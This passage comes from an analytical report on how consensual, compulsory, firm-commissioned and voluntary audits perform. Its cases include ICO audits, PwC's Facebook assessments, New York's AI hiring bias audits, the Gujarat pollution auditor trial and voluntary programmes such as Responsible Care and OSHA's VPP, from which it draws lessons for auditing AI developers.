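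Wrong guesses about which group candidates belong to can make a biased tool pass. In an invented example, a tool selects 50% of one group and 35% of another group of equal size, so the ratio is 70% and the tool fails. If the company puts 20% of each group in the wrong category, the measured rates become 47% and 38%. The ratio rises to about 81%, and the tool passes even though it treats candidates the same way as before. A company could run this check every month in good faith without learning that it does not work.

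The companies accepted all 296 of the ICO's recommendations, 97% in full and 3% in part. They gave the audits 9.7 out of 10 for improving their understanding of the privacy risks in their tools, which suggests that they had not known about all of the problems. The ICO followed up with companies that still had significant risks or areas of non-compliance and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards" the recommendations, which does not necessarily mean that they had fixed the failures.

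The auditors mainly read documents, including system designs, and interviewed staff. They could have missed faults that appeared only when a tool was in use and that the company had not recorded. The published report does not identify any company, so a candidate cannot use it to find out whether a particular tool treated them unlawfully.

### The compulsory audit of the Department for Education

In 2019, the ICO received complaints about the Department for Education's National Pupil Database. It first discussed a consensual audit. Tes, an education magazine, reports that the ICO then decided on a compulsory one because of the volume and type of data and the ages of the people it described. The ICO issued an assessment notice in December 2019, and its auditors visited offices in London, Coventry and Sheffield from 24 February to 4 March 2020.

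The ICO made 139 recommendations to the Department for Education and classed over 60% of them as urgent or high priority. It concluded that the department was not prioritising data protection and that this had severely damaged its ability to comply with the law. The department's *Data Protection ICO Audit Closure Summary* (2023) lists 38 recommendations on governance, 26 on data sharing and 24 on information risk. The auditors found that nobody in the department oversaw how it governed information, and that "internal cultural barriers and attitudes" were preventing improvement.

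The best-known failure involved a different database, the Learning Records Service. According to the ICO's *Department for Education warned after gambling companies benefit from learning records database* (2022), the Department for Education had failed to prevent unauthorised access to children's data. The failure came to light at about the time of the audit, but the audit did not uncover it. The department says it extended the audit to help the ICO investigate a breach that had already been reported. In its reprimand, a formal warning without a fine, the ICO (2022) also says the audit did not arise from the incident.

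The compulsory audit therefore exposed weak controls across the department, but it did not discover the misuse. The department also made the audit more useful by consenting to include the second database. After the incident, the department removed 2,600 organisations' access to that database.

The case also does not show that a consensual audit would have failed. The department accepted every recommendation, and the ICO had chosen compulsion because of the risk. The ICO's manual describes a similar decision about an unnamed organisation, which had agreed to a consensual audit before the ICO issued an assessment notice. Compulsory audits can therefore include organisations that were willing to be audited.

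The Department for Education took years to make corrections, publishing its closure summary in October 2023, more than three and a half years after the auditors' visit. By then it had created a data protection team, introduced risk assessments for all data sharing with third parties and begun publicly disclosing those shares every quarter. It also reported that it had answered every information rights request on time in the last quarter of 2022. But only 35% of staff had completed its data protection awareness course, which it had won approval to make mandatory in September 2022. The department was still reporting on its corrections in its *Data Protection ICO Audit Closure Summary* (2025).

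Compulsion did not make the full findings public either. Whittaker, in *DfE dodges data transparency as it plans new pupil register*, reports that the department refused to release the complete audit report and has published only a summary. It claimed the report "may distract" from its plans to collect more information about children.

### Why the totals do not settle the question

The table puts the main results side by side. Some of the police audits also count towards the totals for 2022–23.

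| Audits | Recommendations | Accepted at least in part | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ICO audits, 2022–23 | Over 1,500 in 71 audits | Over 99% | 96% of accepted recommendations complete or in progress |
| Police and criminal justice, consensual | 1,075 in 16 audits | 97% | 55% of accepted urgent recommendations unfinished |
| AI recruitment tools, consensual | 296 | 100% | Companies with significant outstanding risks had started work |
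| Department for Education, compulsory | 139 in one audit | 100% | The department reported on its corrections in 2023 and 2025 |

The department received about twice as many recommendations as the average police or justice agency, but its audit covered seven areas and each of the police audits covered no more than three. Per area, the department received about 20 recommendations and the police and justice agencies about 24. The share of urgent or high-priority recommendations was similar, at over 60% for the department and 69% for the police and justice agencies. By these measures, the consensual audits were no milder than the department's compulsory one.

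This is surprising, because the ICO issues assessment notices to organisations it already suspects, and that selection alone should raise the number of findings. Under the ICO's manual, staff must review whether they should have used compulsion if a compulsory audit finds only a few minor breaches.

Several things could explain why they did not do so here. The police and justice agencies may have been in as bad a state as the department, or their cooperation may have helped auditors find more. Auditors may also write a similar number of recommendations whatever they find. One auditor might list five missing contracts separately, while another might cover all five in one recommendation. There was only one compulsory audit, so the figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

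These figures suggest that consensual audits do more than confirm that well-run organisations are well run. Half of the police and justice ratings were "limited", and the recruitment audits found unlawful practices in products that companies were selling. The figures can't show how many failures the auditors missed, or what they would have found at the organisations that refused an audit.

### When a company disputes the findings

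The ICO's audits of credit reference agencies show more clearly what compulsion adds. These agencies hold financial records that lenders use to check borrowers. In 2018, the ICO began investigating their use of personal data for direct marketing, a separate part of their business. It carried out compulsory audits of the three largest agencies, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, and of three other data brokers, as reported in SCL's *ICO finds “widespread and systemic data protection failings” at credit reference agencies* (2020).

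The ICO found systemic non-compliance at all three agencies. BusinessCloud reports that much of the processing was "invisible", meaning that people did not know the companies were collecting and using their data. It probably affected millions of adults. In its foreword to *Investigation into data protection compliance in the direct marketing data broking sector* (2020), the ICO explains that people can't assert their rights without transparency. They are also unlikely to complain about processing they don't know about, so a regulator that waits for complaints may never learn of it.

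All three agencies made improvements, and Equifax and TransUnion also withdrew some products and services. Experian did not accept that the law required the remaining changes. According to the ICO, Experian would not send privacy information directly to individuals or stop using credit reference data for direct marketing. The ICO issued an enforcement notice that gave the company nine months to make changes or risk further action, including a fine of up to £20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

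Nothing comparable appears in the results of the consensual audits, where organisations accepted almost every recommendation. Most of the common recommendations were for better records, training or contracts, which take staff time but rarely threaten a source of income. By contrast, the ICO asked Experian to change how it made money. A company in that position has much more reason to refuse an audit or reject its findings than one that needs to update its training.

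Experian appealed. In 2023, the First-tier Tribunal replaced the notice with a much narrower one, and in 2024 the Upper Tribunal dismissed the ICO's appeal against that decision. The First-tier Tribunal had rejected some of what the ICO treated as breaches, so a count of failures taken from the ICO's 2020 announcement would be too high. Tribunals rarely review the findings of consensual audits, because an organisation that accepts a recommendation has no reason to appeal. The near-total acceptance of these recommendations may mean that the auditors were right, or that organisations found it easier to agree than to dispute them.

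## What happens when the law requires an audit but the firm picks the auditor?

The companies that refused ICO audits in 2011 could do so because no law required them to accept. A mandated private audit removes that choice but lets the firm hire and pay the auditor. This costs the state little and in principle reaches firms that would never volunteer. But an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client, and the firm may have a say in what the auditor examines. The cases of Facebook's privacy controls, hiring software in New York and factory pollution in India show how much can go wrong between the legal requirement for an audit and the auditor's findings.

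### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection regulator, issued a privacy order against Facebook. Like an earlier order against Google, it required a "comprehensive privacy program" and an outside assessment every two years. David Vladeck, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said auditors would make sure the companies were keeping the promises in their privacy policies. In an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, Chris Hoofnagle of Berkeley says regulators depend on such monitoring because the companies are so rich that ordinary fines don't matter to them.

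Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. In its 2017 report, PwC concluded that "Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy. Courthouse News says the report covered February 2015 to February 2017.

PwC wrote the 2017 report after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* reports that Facebook knew about the misuse by then. The audit did not reveal the misuse, and it is unclear whether Facebook kept it from PwC or PwC knew and did not tell the FTC.

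The method made such a miss likely. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018), a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, examined the public versions of the Facebook and Google assessments and found that both companies had chosen a type of audit called an attestation. In an attestation, the company's managers first assert that their privacy program meets criteria they select themselves, and list the controls (policies and procedures) that support each assertion. The auditor then looks for evidence that those controls exist and work, and gives an opinion based on the managers' assertions. Gray quotes a security expert who compares this kind of certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar.

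Facebook's program had nine assertions and 61 controls, according to correspondence about the 2013 assessment that EPIC (2018) also obtained. The number of controls shows little about how hard the auditor tested them. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company has a strong password policy, or can try to set up an account with a weak password, and only the second test would reveal that the policy isn't working. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that the professional standard PwC used required only a "reasonable basis" for conclusions, so written policies often served as evidence. A company could also change the standard from one assessment to the next, as Facebook did.

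Google's assessment covered just seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy program and employees working on it. The public version of its first report was 22 pages long, and Hoofnagle asked how such a short document could cover all of Google's products. The assessor sorted user data into only three categories. A later assessment left out Motorola for more than a year after Google bought it.

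Gray argues that the FTC's privacy cases usually come from problems a company overlooked or did not properly disclose, rather than from deliberate wrongdoing. An auditor who starts from the managers' account of their controls will rarely examine anything the managers haven't already examined.

Her evidence has gaps because she worked from heavily redacted reports and could not see the contracts between the companies and their auditors. She complained, for instance, that the reports did not show how Facebook's privacy program dealt with companies Facebook had bought. The correspondence that EPIC obtained later that year partly fills this gap. Facebook applied the program to an acquired company's technology when it built that technology into its own products, and gave PwC the documents.

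Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner also audited Facebook in 2011 and 2012, at about the time the order took effect, and produced two reports. Gray says the regulator required Facebook to make 45 detailed privacy changes. PwC's 2017 report was clean, but the contrast doesn't only reflect a difference between auditors, because the Irish regulator was applying stricter European data protection law. The Irish audits do show that an auditor who set their own criteria could find plenty to correct.

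### Was PwC asked the wrong question?

PwC's defence is that it performed an assessment, not an audit. In this narrower professional sense, an audit measures a company against criteria set in advance, while an assessment certifies that the company meets its own standard. PwC appeared to concede this difference to The New York Times, according to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy*. PwC (2018) also restricted the use of its 2017 report, which became public the next year, to Facebook's management and the FTC. Google's assessor went further and disclaimed responsibility for whether Google complied with privacy laws.

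This explains why PwC could follow its instructions and still miss what mattered, but it is a weaker defence of the conclusion PwC signed. In 2012, the FTC told a human rights group that the auditor would have to certify that Facebook's controls had "adequately protected" users' information throughout each period. An auditor who has checked management's list of controls can report on that list, but "sufficient effectiveness" in protecting privacy is a much broader claim. Gray also points out that the profession's standards do not allow an auditor to leave out factors that would change the conclusion.

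The FTC shares the blame. It could have demanded the material behind an assessment, and companies had to answer its inquiries within ten days. It could also object to an assessment's scope, as it did in 2017 when it accused another company, Upromise, of submitting assessments that covered too little. A regulator that doesn't use these powers may be worse off than one with no assessment, because a clean report can protect the firm. In a 2015 case against LifeLock, an FTC commissioner argued in dissent that the agency should not fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it.

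PwC's next report, covering 2017 to February 2019, instead found that Facebook had not effectively implemented the safeguards the order required, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The Hill obtained the report in the same week that the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion over the same failings. PwC was still Facebook's auditor, so an auditor chosen by its client can find failures. But by the time PwC reported them, the Cambridge Analytica affair had been public for about a year, and the FTC no longer needed an audit to learn that something was wrong.

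Under the new terms of the 2019 settlement, the FTC approves the assessor, who must identify any gaps and report to the FTC, the Department of Justice and a committee of Facebook's board, according to *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021). Protti was Facebook's chief privacy officer for product. The new assessor, Protiviti, reported "gaps and weaknesses" in its first assessment. This fits the idea that better terms produce more candid reports, although an assessor who starts after a $5 billion fine also has less reason to be lenient.

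The public learned little from the change. Facebook and the FTC redacted the specific weaknesses, according to MLex's *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. MLex obtained more of the report later in 2021, but *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) reports that it was still impossible to judge whether Facebook was fully complying.

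### New York's missing bias audits

Facebook had to hire an auditor, but under New York City's Local Law 144, many employers have decided for themselves whether they need one.

The law took effect in 2023 and covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and they must post the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares the selection rates of demographic groups. Under the four-fifths rule, a rate below 80% of the highest group's rate suggests possible discrimination.

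Wright et al. (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that 18 (fewer than 5%) had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched more widely and found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had estimated that more than 98% of those companies used hiring software.

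A missing audit report does not prove that an employer broke the law. Before passing the law, the city council narrowed it to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that employers have broad discretion to decide whether their tools qualify. Some employers have stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that is hiding a biased tool from one that has no tool.

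When employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, they can opt out of an audit that was supposed to be compulsory. Those whose tools do badly have more reason than others to opt out, so the published audits may make hiring software look fairer than it is, even if every auditor calculates correctly.

The city's enforcement did little to correct this. It relied on complaints, and candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer used. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints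 and the accuracy of its compliance checks, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

The Comptroller's staff rechecked 32 companies that the department had already examined. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 "potential" violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. If all 17 were real and there were no others, the department had detected only about 6% of them. The true rate could be higher, because some of the 17 may not have been violations, or lower, because the Comptroller's staff may have missed some too. Both teams looked at the same companies, so the choice of companies can't explain the gap.

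Private auditors' dependence on their clients is only part of the problem in New York. The inspectors who missed so much worked for the public authority that enforces the law, and it was barely checking whether employers complied. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) counts 13 recommendations from the Comptroller, and DCI Consulting reports that the department has committed to adopting most of them. DCI carries out bias audits itself, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.

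The Comptroller reviewed the department, not the private auditors, so the recheck gives no error rate for the bias audits. These audits measure only differences in selection rates by race and gender, and many employers don't have that information about their applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

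The rules also allow an audit to exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the report discloses this. The exclusion can determine the result. Suppose a tool selected 50% of men in each of two years, but 30% of women in the first year and 44% in the second, with equal numbers of applicants each year. Over both years, women's selection rate is 74% of men's, which suggests possible discrimination. In the second year alone it is 88%, and the tool looks fine. The company may have a good reason to leave out the first year, such as having since replaced the software, but readers of the report would need to know that reason to judge the result.

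The defence that auditors answered a narrower question is much stronger here than in Facebook's case. City law required a calculation of selection rates, and auditors who supplied one complied. Gerchick et al. report that some auditors have themselves argued that these calculations are not complete evaluations of hiring tools. An employer would mislead people by presenting the calculation as proof that its software is fair. Applicants gain little from it in any case. Consumer Reports, which took part in a study of the law, says in *New Research* that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits.

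### A trial that changed who picks the auditor

Neither American case shows how auditors would have reported if their clients had not chosen them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

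In practice, the regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Plants in the trial's comparison group said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers made several changes:

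- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

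Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. The table compares what auditors and colleges found at the same plants. The percentages are approximate and derived from the researchers' regression results.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plant picks and pays the auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
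| According to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, then, auditors wrongly passed 29% of readings. The new system cut false passes by about 80%.

The pattern of the readings doesn't fit a partly innocent explanation for the original gap, which is that auditors arranged their visits in advance, so plants could run their pollution controls properly on the day and turn them down afterwards. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors under the old system put 73% of plants just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it. The rechecks put only 19% in that range, and 59% above the limit. Plants would have needed remarkable control over their emissions for so many to land just under the limit on audit days.

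The clearest evidence comes from audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when researchers assigned and paid them than when the audited company chose them. Their skills and equipment were the same under both systems, so the terms of the audit must account for much of the difference.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The researchers think each would be weak alone. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the work, and an auditor who expects rechecks still gains from a reputation for leniency if plants do the hiring. Bonuses for accuracy came later, and reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped just as the bonuses began. That suggests the bonuses helped, though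 the evidence is weaker because they weren't assigned at random.

### Reported pollution and actual pollution

Reported pollution rose under the reform even though actual pollution fell. Auditors at the reformed plants reported pollution 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) higher than auditors at the other plants. After the researchers used the rechecks to adjust for actual pollution, the difference was 0.21, enough to remove nearly 70% of the original under-reporting. A regulator who judged the new system by the auditors' reports alone could have concluded that it had made the plants dirtier.

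About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution directly. Average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The improvement came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference is partly due to a few plants in the comparison group with extremely high readings, and limiting the influence of those readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

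The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but few seem to have come within the limit. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. The regulator also learned of small violations from honest audits, but plants had little reason to fix them.

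About 30% of plants also filed no audit report in a given year, under either system, even though the law required them to take part. Some had closed or said the rules did not cover them, and others took the risk of not filing. The researchers found signs that the plants that did not file under the old system included especially dirty ones. As in New York, the legal duty limited firms' freedom to avoid an audit but did not end it.

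Gujarat's auditors had to measure a set list of pollutants at set places, and many reported numbers that they had probably not measured, so they can't claim they were asked a narrower question. Their best excuse is price, since an auditor who insisted on doing the work properly would have lost clients to cheaper competitors. That is a reason to blame the market's design as well as the auditors, and it suggests that tougher professional rules would have achieved little while plants could still choose their own auditors.

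The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. It also needed a willing regulator. Gujarat's pollution board approved the changes and had staff on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

An authority could assign and pay auditors of AI developers in much the same way. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year where auditors need time to learn how a client works, as they surely would with an AI developer. Rechecking an auditor's work would be harder. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later, but a developer may have changed its model or filters by then. The authority would have to make the developer keep a working copy of the system the auditor tested, including its safeguards and connected tools.

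## Who volunteers for scrutiny, and what do they admit?

In Gujarat, some especially polluting plants seem to have skipped audits that the law required. A voluntary programme might miss even more of the worst polluters. Three American voluntary programmes have run long enough to test this, and in one of them the firms that joined polluted more, for their size and industry, than those that stayed out.

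Responsible Care is a programme the chemical industry runs for itself. King and Lenox compared its members with other chemical firms in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) recognise workplaces with exemplary safety systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed VPP in detail in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). Performance Track was the EPA's programme for plants that promised to do more for the environment than the law required. The EPA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, evaluated it in *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007).

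The table gives the rules at the time of those studies.

| | Responsible Care | VPP | Performance Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1989 | 1982 | 2000 |
| Entry rules | Join the trade association and adopt ten principles and six codes of practice | A safety system in place for a year, injury rates below the industry average, no open enforcement action and no wilful violation in the past three years | An environmental management system, public outreach, a record of compliance and two to four promises of improvement over three years |
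| Who checks members | Each company assesses itself every year | OSHA staff visit, with volunteers from other member sites, and members report every year | The EPA screens applicants, and members report every year |
| Main reward | A better reputation | No routine inspections | Public recognition, low priority for routine inspections and lighter paperwork |

### Dirtier firms joined Responsible Care

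By the late 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and industry polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. A careful company could therefore lose its good reputation because of a careless one's accident. Chemical companies created Responsible Care to raise standards across their trade association and thereby improve public opinion of the industry.

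The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

To see what members actually did, King and Lenox used a public register to which US law requires manufacturers to report their toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and then calculated a score for each plant:

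relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size in that line of business

A positive score means a plant is dirtier than its peers. Without this adjustment, members would have looked worse simply because they were larger.

Members still had higher relative emissions than non-members and tended to work in the dirtier parts of the industry. They were also larger, more dependent on chemicals and better known, which the researchers measured by asking business students which companies or brands they recognised. A well-known company that pollutes heavily has the most to lose from public hostility. After an accident, it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen" because once good and bad companies have adopted the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart.

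The earlier invented example of 100 firms assumed that firms hiding a failure would be less likely to accept an audit. Such firms had no such reason to avoid Responsible Care, because outsiders would not inspect them. The same motive could draw well-known AI developers, whatever their safety records, into voluntary programmes that examine little.

Joining did not seem to make companies improve faster. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox instead compared each firm or plant with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that estimate of the programme's effect relied only on firms that joined or left during the study, so it is a weak test. King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement and more confident that it did not speed it up.

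There are other possible explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study also did not measure some things the codes cover, such as worker accidents.

Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the rate of improvement rose after Responsible Care began. But members improved no faster than they had before, so the acceleration came from firms outside the programme. Someone who looked only at the industry total might have concluded that the codes worked. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by turning public attention to non-members.

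### Better than which other firms?

Performance Track and VPP screened their applicants, so their members should have been better than average. They mostly were, but comparing them with the average is a poor test.

The EPA Office of Inspector General took a random sample of 40 Performance Track members and found that most had better records of compliance and toxic releases than their sectors, but some had worse. Its report also summarises an EPA-funded 2006 study by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash. They found that the plants the EPA accepted had better environmental records than the applicants it rejected, but did not find that members outperformed comparable plants that had never applied. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) concluded that members "simply could not be shown to be top performers". Their willingness to engage with government and community groups distinguished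 them most.

These findings can all be true. Suppose a sector has 20 modern plants with two violations each and 80 old plants with seven each. If ten of the modern plants join a voluntary programme, its members have two violations each, against a sector average of six. The programme has correctly rejected bad applicants, but its members are no better than the ten modern plants that didn't join, and joining didn't reduce their violations.

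VPP's main statistic has the same problem. According to OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs*, an evaluation of 2024 injury rates, 1,006 member sites outside construction had 53% fewer recordable injuries and illnesses per worker, on average, than their industries. OSHA calculates from such comparisons that members avoided thousands of injuries. But a site needs a below-average rate to join, so part of the gap existed before the sites became members.

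Small sites can also have below-average injury rates by luck. In a hypothetical industry with three injuries a year per 100 workers, a 50-worker site of average safety would have 4.5 injuries over three years, on average. A site of the same size that was 50% more dangerous would average 6.75. If injuries happen independently, it would still have a 20% chance of recording four or fewer and looking safer than average. For an equally dangerous site with 500 workers, the chance of looking safer than average is under 1%. In 2008, about 39% of VPP sites had no more than 100 workers. OSHA also visits applicants to examine their safety systems, which should keep out some sites that were just lucky.

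A comparison with similar sites outside the programme would deal with much of this. GAO criticised OSHA in 2009 for never making one. OSHA had paid The Gallup Organization to study the programme's effects in 2005, but only 34% of the sites completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers. GAO judged the results unreliable.

### Members that fell short

The chemical association's policy was to remove companies that persistently ignored Responsible Care, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had removed none for failing to meet the requirements. It had begun to offer help to companies that seemed slow to meet them. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association also had a legal reason for its reluctance, because competition law often restricts the penalties rival companies can impose on each other.

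The inspector general also found that Performance Track had kept plants that did not meet its standards, and warned that they reduced the value of the brand for other members.

The VPP records show in more detail what happened after a bad result. The table combines GAO's review with a later one by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013).

| VPP sites with a problem | Number | Left or were leaving | Conditional status or a plan to cut injuries | Stayed with no such step |
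|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker died, January 2003 to August 2008 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 17, with 3 more undecided |
| OSHA cited serious violations, October 2008 to September 2012 | 79 | 22 | 2 | 55 |
| Injury rates above the industry's for three years, 2009 to 2011 | 108 | 5 | 75 | 28 |

OSHA's inspectors had found violations related to some of the deaths, though a death alone does not prove that a site's safety system was bad. OSHA cited one site for seven serious violations, plus one violation for discrepancies in its injury logs, but let it stay in the programme's top tier. Another site remained in the programme after three fatal accidents in about five years.

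OSHA was slow to act on high injury rates partly because of its own rules. Under them, it waited three or four years to establish that a site's average was too high, then gave the site two more years to bring it down. OSHA defended this by saying that injury rates were only one of many factors and that a site above the average was not necessarily failing its workers. Averaging over several years makes sense because a single year's rate can be misleading, especially at a small site. But letting a site keep its exemption from routine inspections for up to six years is harder to justify, and the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that OSHA had not justified it.

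The exemption also hides other failures. OSHA inspected the 79 sites in the table's second row because of deaths, catastrophic injuries, complaints or referrals. If a site had serious violations but no accident or complaint, OSHA had to rely on periodic visits to find them, and these were often late. The watchdog counted 200 sites overdue for a visit, and 127 were still at least six months late after OSHA supplied missing records. The 79 sites, already 4% of the membership, are therefore a minimum.

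Regulators offer such exemptions so that inspectors can concentrate on riskier places. Whether this works depends on who volunteers. Suppose an agency moves 100 inspections from members to non-members, and its inspectors catch every failure. If 10% of members and 20% of non-members have a failure, the agency finds 20 failures instead of 10. If the rate is 20% in both groups, it finds no more failures than before, and the members now know a routine inspection is unlikely.

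An authority that measures a cooperative programme by its size can lose interest in finding members that don't qualify. OSHA gave its regional offices yearly targets for new VPP sites, and the programme more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, from 1,039 to 2,174 sites. In 2008, OSHA also relaxed the injury-rate requirement. For several years it had let two regions save time by checking only one or two of the four parts of a site's safety system, a practice it later dropped because the parts depended on each other.

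The labour department's watchdog also found that OSHA usually followed up with sites it had cited for serious violations, but often only by telephone or by reading the file. OSHA did not ask why the sites' safety systems had failed, or whether its own earlier evaluations should have caught the weaknesses. This criticism applies to any cooperative audit, because each serious violation at a site that has passed a review is a chance to learn what the reviewers are missing. OSHA tightened one rule in May 2013. When a death triggers an inspection, it now marks the site as inactive within ten days while it investigates.

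### What members report about themselves

A VPP site has to report its injury rate to OSHA every year and can eventually lose its membership if the rate is high. GAO compared the reported rates with the ones OSHA noted during visits covering the same periods. The rates differed at 35% of the sampled sites with available data. One site had reported zero when the true rate was 1.7 injuries per 100 workers.

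In the 2013 review, reported rates differed by more than half from other records in 38 of 63 evaluations (60%). The reviewers chose those 63 by judgement, not at random, so the percentage can't be applied to all members. A discrepancy can also be an innocent error or an overstatement.

Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirement for low injury rates to pressure workers not to report injuries. Other employees praised the programme. At one site, it had led to fixes for several safety problems that workers had complained about for years.

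Both accounts are plausible because admitting a hazard has milder consequences for a site than recording an injury. A site that shows OSHA a hazard during its application must fix it before OSHA will approve the site, but that is a small burden given the value of the status. An injury in the log counts against the site for years. A cooperative programme can therefore reveal dangerous machines while discouraging workers from reporting the injuries those machines cause.

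OSHA often lacked the means to verify injury rates. Its regional staff needed workers' medical information to do so, and they needed written approval from the national office to get it. In almost 80% of cases, they made their visits without that approval. GAO concluded that the national office had no assurance that anyone had verified the rates.

OSHA now collects the figures through an online portal and says it confirms they are correct. Its *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), which took effect in June, also updates the rules on access to medical records. The same update creates two new membership levels, VPP Elite and VPP Emeritus, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Realigns VPP Core Elements*.

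Responsible Care relied even more on members' own accounts. Each company assessed its progress, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. The association told companies to "move at the pace that's right for them", so a slow company could report its progress truthfully without admitting failure.

King and Lenox could test the voluntary programme only because a separate law required every plant above a certain size to report its emissions, whether or not its owner was a member. They note that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

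Members of Performance Track publicly promised to improve in specific areas and reported on their progress every year, so the inspector general could check whether they had kept their promises. Of 30 sampled members, only two had met all their commitments.

The other 28 had failed on a strict reading, though a member could keep three of its four promises and still be among them. The promises also went beyond what the law required, and a programme that punished every miss would encourage members to promise less. Even so, the public learns more from a missed target than from a kept promise to make "ongoing" reductions of no stated size.

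### Peer review with a regulator behind it

The nuclear power industry also reviews itself, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which plant operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, claimed that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox compared his account with Responsible Care and looked for differences between the two programs that might explain the contrast.

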